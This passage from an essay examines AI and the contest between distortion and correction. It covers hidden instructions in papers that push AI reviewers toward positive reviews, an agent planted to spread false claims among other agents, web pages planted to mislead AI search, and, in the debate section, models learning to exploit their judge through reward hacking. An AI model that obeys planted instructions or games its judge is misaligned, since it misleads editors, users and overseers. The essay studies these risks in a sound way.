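Researchers have also tried to influence AI systems that help review their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 papers on the preprint site arXiv that contained instructions invisible to human readers, such as a demand for a positive review. The true number could be higher, because the search looked for particular phrases and authors could delete the instructions before posting a paper publicly. One defence was that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI improperly. The paper rejects this explanation because the instructions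 consistently served the authors' interests, though it accepts that some authors may have copied them naively.

In controlled studies, such instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses that AI reviewers reported, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026).

Visible changes to a paper can also sway AI reviewers, so banning hidden text wouldn't solve the problem. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded only the abstracts of papers. When the first AI review had recommended rejection, the rewording succeeded more than half the time. It also raised the scores for soundness and significance, although the science hadn't changed. If editors rely more on AI reviews, authors will have more reason to do this, and editors will learn less about the research from the reviews, as in Frankel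 and Kartik's model.

### False beliefs among AI agents

AI systems increasingly read what other AI systems have written. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) simulated groups of six AI agents that exchanged messages, kept memories and searched a small artificial web. In each group, one agent had instructions to promote a false claim, and the other five judged the claim for themselves. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could find.

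Yu and colleagues tested ten models on 540 invented claims. When asked directly, the models accepted between 0 and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds of interaction, the five agents accepted between 33.7 and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the fewest, averaging 35.1%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 50.4%. Greater effort to distort had little added effect. In groups with five honest agents, raising the number of promoters from one to five increased acceptance only from 84.4 to 88.5%.

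Removing the promoter halfway through changed acceptance by less than one percentage point, because the articles and memories remained. Corrections helped more than general warnings:

| Defence (with a small open model, Qwen3-8B) | Share of honest agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labelling the original background pages as official | 83.4% |
| Reminding agents to think independently | 79.7% |
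| Publishing articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
| Sending a correction to every agent | 27.8% |

Sending a correction requires knowing that the claim is false, but a reminder works without that knowledge. The claims were also about things that don't exist and that the background pages never mentioned, so the agents were searching a data void. A false claim about a familiar subject would have met more opposition.

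Yu and colleagues describe a similar case outside the laboratory. In a 2026 investigation, paid services published promotional articles about a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

### Are high-stakes questions harder to distort?

Most of the clearest successes at manipulation concerned obscure subjects, which suggests that people can trust AI answers more on questions that many others care about. But those questions also have larger audiences, so heavy coverage makes them safer only if it grows faster than what a manipulator could gain. Suppose an AI system repeats a false claim once a fifth of the pages on a subject make it, and each planted page costs $50. Manipulating the answer to a question with 400 honest pages and a million readers then takes 100 planted pages and costs $5,000. For a question with four honest pages and 10,000 readers,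 it takes one page and costs $50. The manipulator pays half a cent per reader in both cases.

AI systems also read only some of the pages on a subject. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, questions about cancelling a Comcast internet contract were among the most exposed to altered pages, even though people discuss the subject widely, because the same forum threads kept appearing. The tests on weight-loss supplements never returned an altered page, probably because health authorities and other sites that the public can't edit dominated the results. The subject also affected how often the systems repeated what they found. When an altered page appeared, the reports mentioned an invented roadside assistance company 45 to 100% of the time and an invented cryptocurrency investment 0 to 30% of the time.

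High-stakes topics don't always have good coverage. Someone considering an unapproved compound has a lot to lose and little reliable information to read. Stakes can also rise before coverage does, as in the first hours after an attack or a bank failure. Chinese politics receives heavy coverage in Chinese, but the state controls much of it.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill data voids in advance. But the companies and news organisations would have to guess which of thousands of voids a manipulator will choose, and the manipulator needs to find only one that is profitable.

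## Can AI tools make correction keep pace with the stakes?

Filling thousands of data voids by hand would cost more than anyone is likely to pay. AI makes it cheap to research and write corrections, but also to write planted pages. The contest model shows when cheaper tools change who wins.

In the basic version, a dollar bought each side the same amount of persuasion. Now let T and D count pieces of persuasion, such as articles or replies, which cost the truth-seekers c_T each and the distorters c_D each. Each side still adds pieces until one more costs as much as it gains, so the earlier conditions become V_T × D/(T + D)² = c_T and V_D × T/(T + D)² = c_D. Dividing one by the other gives

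D/T = (V_D/c_D) / (V_T/c_T)

If AI makes both sides' pieces ten times cheaper, each side publishes ten times as much for the same money, and the truth prevails as often as before. Only the relative cost of distortion and correction matters. Suppose the distorter would gain 10 and the truth-seeker 5, so that the truth prevails 33% of the time. That figure falls to 5% if only distortion becomes ten times cheaper and rises to 83% if only correction does.

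But if the correction budget is fixed, an equal rise in the stakes cancels a cost advantage, just as it cancels the truth's built-in advantage in the earlier model. For correction to keep pace with rising stakes, either the cost advantage or the budget has to keep growing.

### Where checking is cheap

Formal proof is the most favourable case. Someone writes a proof as code, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. Checking is quick, and a sound checker rejects an invalid proof no matter how much anyone spends on it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% came with such code, the Xena Project reported in November. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. A proof checker catches errors of that kind, although a person still has to confirm that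 the code states the theorem the manuscript claims to prove.

Proofs in ordinary prose take far more work to check. When mathematicians graded AI systems' solutions to math problems, some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that they took hours to decipher, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

Outside mathematics, how hard a claim is to check depends largely on whether good evidence already exists. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes two kinds of false claim about elections. Anyone can check a claim about when the polls close against an official website. A video that seems to show a poll worker destroying ballots takes a minute to post with a false caption, but it is much harder to check because someone who knows what happened has to investigate and explain it.

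### AI forecasters as cheap informed traders

Prediction markets pay people for research, so cheaper research should make prices more accurate. In Grossman and Stiglitz's formula, a price that reflected 89% of the variation in what informed traders know would reflect about 99% if research became ten times cheaper.

The cost has already fallen by much more than that for some questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system built by the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8. It cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A rival system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 5 to 10%. A team of human superforecasters would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

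A trader who corrects a 5-point error earns about 2.5 cents per contract on average, so recovering the cost of an $8 forecast takes at least 320 contracts, while a $20,000 forecast takes 800,000. Cheap forecasts could protect many markets that were too small to attract research, but not the smallest ones in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, where a correction took about four contracts.

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a bot would win the site's summer tournament at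 15%, and in September AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from another benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by people, disputes that conclusion in *Not So Fast*. The company says that AI hasn't matched its superforecasters in work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also points out that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. According to Metaculus, a typical question in the spring asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

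Inexpensive AI forecasts help traders correct market prices more than they help manipulators distort them. A manipulator's main expense is the money it loses to better-informed traders, and AI increases the number of those traders. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because it had already taken most of the easy money and others had begun to compete for the rest.

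The advantage is weaker if most traders rely on similar systems. A planted web page could then mislead many of them at once, and their agreement would make the price look well supported. In Metaculus's summer comparison, even a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

### AI-written Community Notes

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025, but volunteers' ratings still decide which notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X was showing 86% more notes a day a year later. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, but received only 22% of the ratings. It therefore produced nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as all the other writers combined.

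AI made notes easy to write, but volunteers' time is still scarce, so X designed its AI writer to save it. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note. Another tracks the ratings as they arrive and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit based on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

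These rules steer AI writers toward posts on which raters will agree. An accurate note that splits raters along party lines lowers the writer's hit rate just as a poor note does. DiResta describes a claim that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and both people and AI systems wrote notes about it. X published none of the notes because too few raters from different sides agreed.

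AI notes seem to win somewhat broader agreement than human notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes more helpful on average. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among neutral raters and shrank toward both political extremes, especially on the right. It was larger for health and conspiracy claims than for most other subjects, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content.

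X published 13% of Li and Bakker's AI-written notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the difference. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of notes, two-thirds of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human ones.

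X has since given AI writers with good records earlier access to posts. Half of the posts in the largest feed reach them within about three hours of publication. At the rate of reposting assumed earlier, about 29% of a post's reposts have happened by then, compared with 87% when the median note appears. Raters then need time to respond, so readers see the note some time after the AI writer receives the post.

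DiResta's own AI writer ran into a different problem in getting official information. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and X charges for access to the posts where officials often respond to rumours. DiResta wrote that running it means "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post".

### AI judges for disputed bets

AI could also help settle bets, because UMA's token holders are slow and open to influence. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave 259 disputed Polymarket contracts to five LLMs with web search and told the models to use only information from before the final vote. The best model agreed with the vote in 89.6% of cases and the worst in 71.4%.

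Agreement with the vote isn't the same as accuracy, because the vote can be wrong. The token holders may have been wrong in some of the disagreements, and a model that matched every vote would also have approved the "yes" on the Ukrainian minerals deal. Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a contract's rules whether it would end in a dispute. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

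Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three LLMs the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions and checked their answers against the official results. These were settled questions in general, not disputed ones. When the models voted independently, with more weight for more confident answers, they were right 83.4% of the time. This was only one point better than the best single model because the models often made the same mistakes. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 63 to 77% of the time. Accuracy rose to 97.9% on the 47% of questions where the models were unanimous and most confident. Kota suggests settling those automatically and sending the rest to people.

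Automatic checking is cheap enough to cover every answer. Kota cites a cost of about half a cent per question for an existing AI checker, so checking all 2.1 million answers that Jia and colleagues counted on Polymarket would cost roughly $10,500. But objecting to an answer typically requires a $750 bond, and false alarms would be common. If the models gave a confident answer on 47% of the contracts and were wrong on 2.1% of those, they would object to about 21,000 correct answers, nearly five times the total number of challenges people made. Polymarket's questions may be easier than Kota's, but a person would still need to review each objection before risking a bond on it.

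An average error rate also understates the risk when bets are large. A bettor can run the same model in advance, find a contract that it will settle wrongly, and buy the side that should lose for a few cents. The model relies on the same news reports as human judges, so replacing the token holders with a model would not have protected Emanuel Fabian from bettors' threats.

### Letting two AIs argue

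In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a way for people to judge answers they couldn't check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and each can expose flaws in the other's case.

Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and each of those rests on ten facts. Checking everything means checking 1,000 facts. In a debate, the opponent picks the claim it disputes at each level, and after three choices the judge has one fact to check. An argument ten times as large would need only one more choice. The work of checking would then grow much more slowly than the complexity of the question.

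Early experiments, in 2024, gave mixed results on whether debate helps weaker judges, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but when nobody had hidden information, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

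Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, and human judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The proportion of individual judges who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Groups of judges who combined their answers by weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements and the judge could question it, accuracy didn't improve.

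Weaker AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, says whether the solution is right and why, and a weaker model judges the solution. This helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave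 most of the benefit, which reduces the computation the method needs.

Debate can also lower accuracy when the models are both debaters and judges. When Kota let the three LLMs read each other's reasoning and change their answers, accuracy fell from 83% to 76% because models that were confidently wrong persuaded others to give up correct answers.

Developers may also use debate to train AI systems by rewarding answers that a judge accepts. The system can then learn to game the judge's verdict, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which debate training made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary training by an AI judge. Its form of debate was a simple critique with no assigned sides, much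 like the version that worked for Elasky and colleagues.

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so tangled that its opponent can't find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate format to address this, in which one AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other, the estimator, judges how likely each is to be true. The estimator can therefore cast doubt on the whole claim without locating the false part.

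This method has two mathematical guarantees. An honest estimator can win on average using about as much computation as its dishonest opponent, and an honest prover can always win if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold is unstable. If each step is independently 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, it is only 37% likely. A computer program that passes many overlapping tests gives a more stable argument, because doubts about any one test don't overturn the conclusion. For some true claims, however, every argument that the prover can efficiently construct may be unstable. The first guarantee also assumes that the honest side has roughly as much computation as its opponent, so it needs more when its opponent gets more.

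### Tools for everyone

Some researchers want to give ordinary readers tools like these. The research organisation Forethought uses "AI for epistemics" to mean AI that helps people work out what is true. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five possible tools. One, "community notes for everything", would add context that a large proportion of readers find helpful wherever misleading material appears on the internet. Another, "rhetoric highlighting", would flag persuasive but misleading sentences.

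Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* argues that if people could more easily track what is trustworthy, "we might end up in an equilibrium which rewards honesty". With such tools, liars would suffer more from losing their reputation, though anonymous accounts would still suffer little.

One objection is that a shared tool becomes a target, because distorting a checker that ten million people rely on is worth far more than distorting any one page it checks. X's AI writer already considers sources that users suggest when they request a note, so interested parties can influence what it reads, although raters still decide whether a note is shown. Owners can influence a shared tool too. DiResta notes that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes, and that X's owner often amplifies conspiracy theories about elections. X has published its writer's code, so outsiders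 can inspect it.

A reader similarly asked Forethought whether people would trust the models not to be subtly biased. Forethought agreed that this matters and expects developers to find and fix some problems as they go. It also suggests "epistemic virtue evals", which test whether a model reasons and informs people well.

Users may also ignore accurate tools. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, observed that smart people with AI on their phones still repeat claims they could quickly refute by asking it. His own movement is campaigning for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development. When two forecasting systems put the chance of such a treaty at 1% and 2.2%, he reported setting the answers aside because he thought the question was unlike those the systems had proved good at answering. He may have been right, since AI experts have sometimes predicted AI's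 progress better than superforecasters, but people can give the same reason for rejecting any forecast they dislike.

Someone also has to pay for correction. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects that anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly, and that building them will eventually stop being the hard part. A company defending a profitable claim has a reason to buy that computing power, while the people it misleads each have little reason. In the earlier example where 1,000 people shared the benefit of the truth, correction would have to become 100 times cheaper than distortion to win half the time.

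### Paying for correction in proportion to the stakes

Cheaper checking does the most good when its funding also grows with the stakes. A *bounty* gives whoever exposes a distortion a share of the money involved. A *levy* takes a small percentage of some activity, such as trading, and spends it on checking. Suppose that checking costs a tenth as much as distortion. The table shows how often the truth prevails if checkers have a fixed budget of 1, a levy that raises 1% of what the distorter could gain, or a bounty worth 20% of that gain:

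| Distorter's possible gain | Fixed budget | Levy | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 79% | 32% | 67% |
| 100 | 32% | 32% | 67% |
| 1,600 | 8% | 32% | 67% |

Without the cost advantage of AI checking, the truth's chances would be 10% under the levy and 17% under the bounty at every level of stakes. Cheap AI checking raises those chances, and the funding rule keeps them from falling as the stakes rise.

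The False Claims Act pays bounties of this kind, but it works only where a court can establish what happened and recover money. Such rewards already attract weak claims, and AI could add to them. X's rule for AI writers suggests a remedy, letting people submit more claims if their earlier ones have held up.

A levy is easiest to collect where people already trade. Kalshi and Polymarket together handled about $24 billion of trading in April 2026, so a 0.01% levy would have raised about $2.4 million that month, up from less than $500,000 in September 2025. Revenue would have grown automatically with trading, but trading volume can be a poor guide to the stakes, as in the earlier example of a flu market.

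Bonds instead make distortion more expensive for the person who posts them. With Polymarket's typical bond of $750, a false answer worth $10,000 to its proposer is unprofitable if challenges succeed at least 93% of the time. For a false answer worth $1 million, they have to succeed more than 99.9% of the time. If the bond were 10% of the possible gain, a 91% success rate would be enough however large the gain.

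A large bond can also deter honest people. If objecting to an answer on a $1 million contract required a $100,000 bond, a small trader who noticed an error couldn't afford to object. A market could instead require large bonds only from people who propose answers, or let many traders share the cost of an objection. Liu and colleagues' plan would similarly increase the tokens voters have at stake with the size of the bet. Kota describes a design by Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, in which the bribe needed to corrupt the system grows faster than its members' total deposits.

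Each of these arrangements needs a measure of the stakes. A betting market records the size of each bet, and a court can estimate what a fraud cost the government. Nobody records how much depends on a rumour about a vaccine or a ballot count, so a funder would have to estimate it, often before knowing whether the rumour was false.
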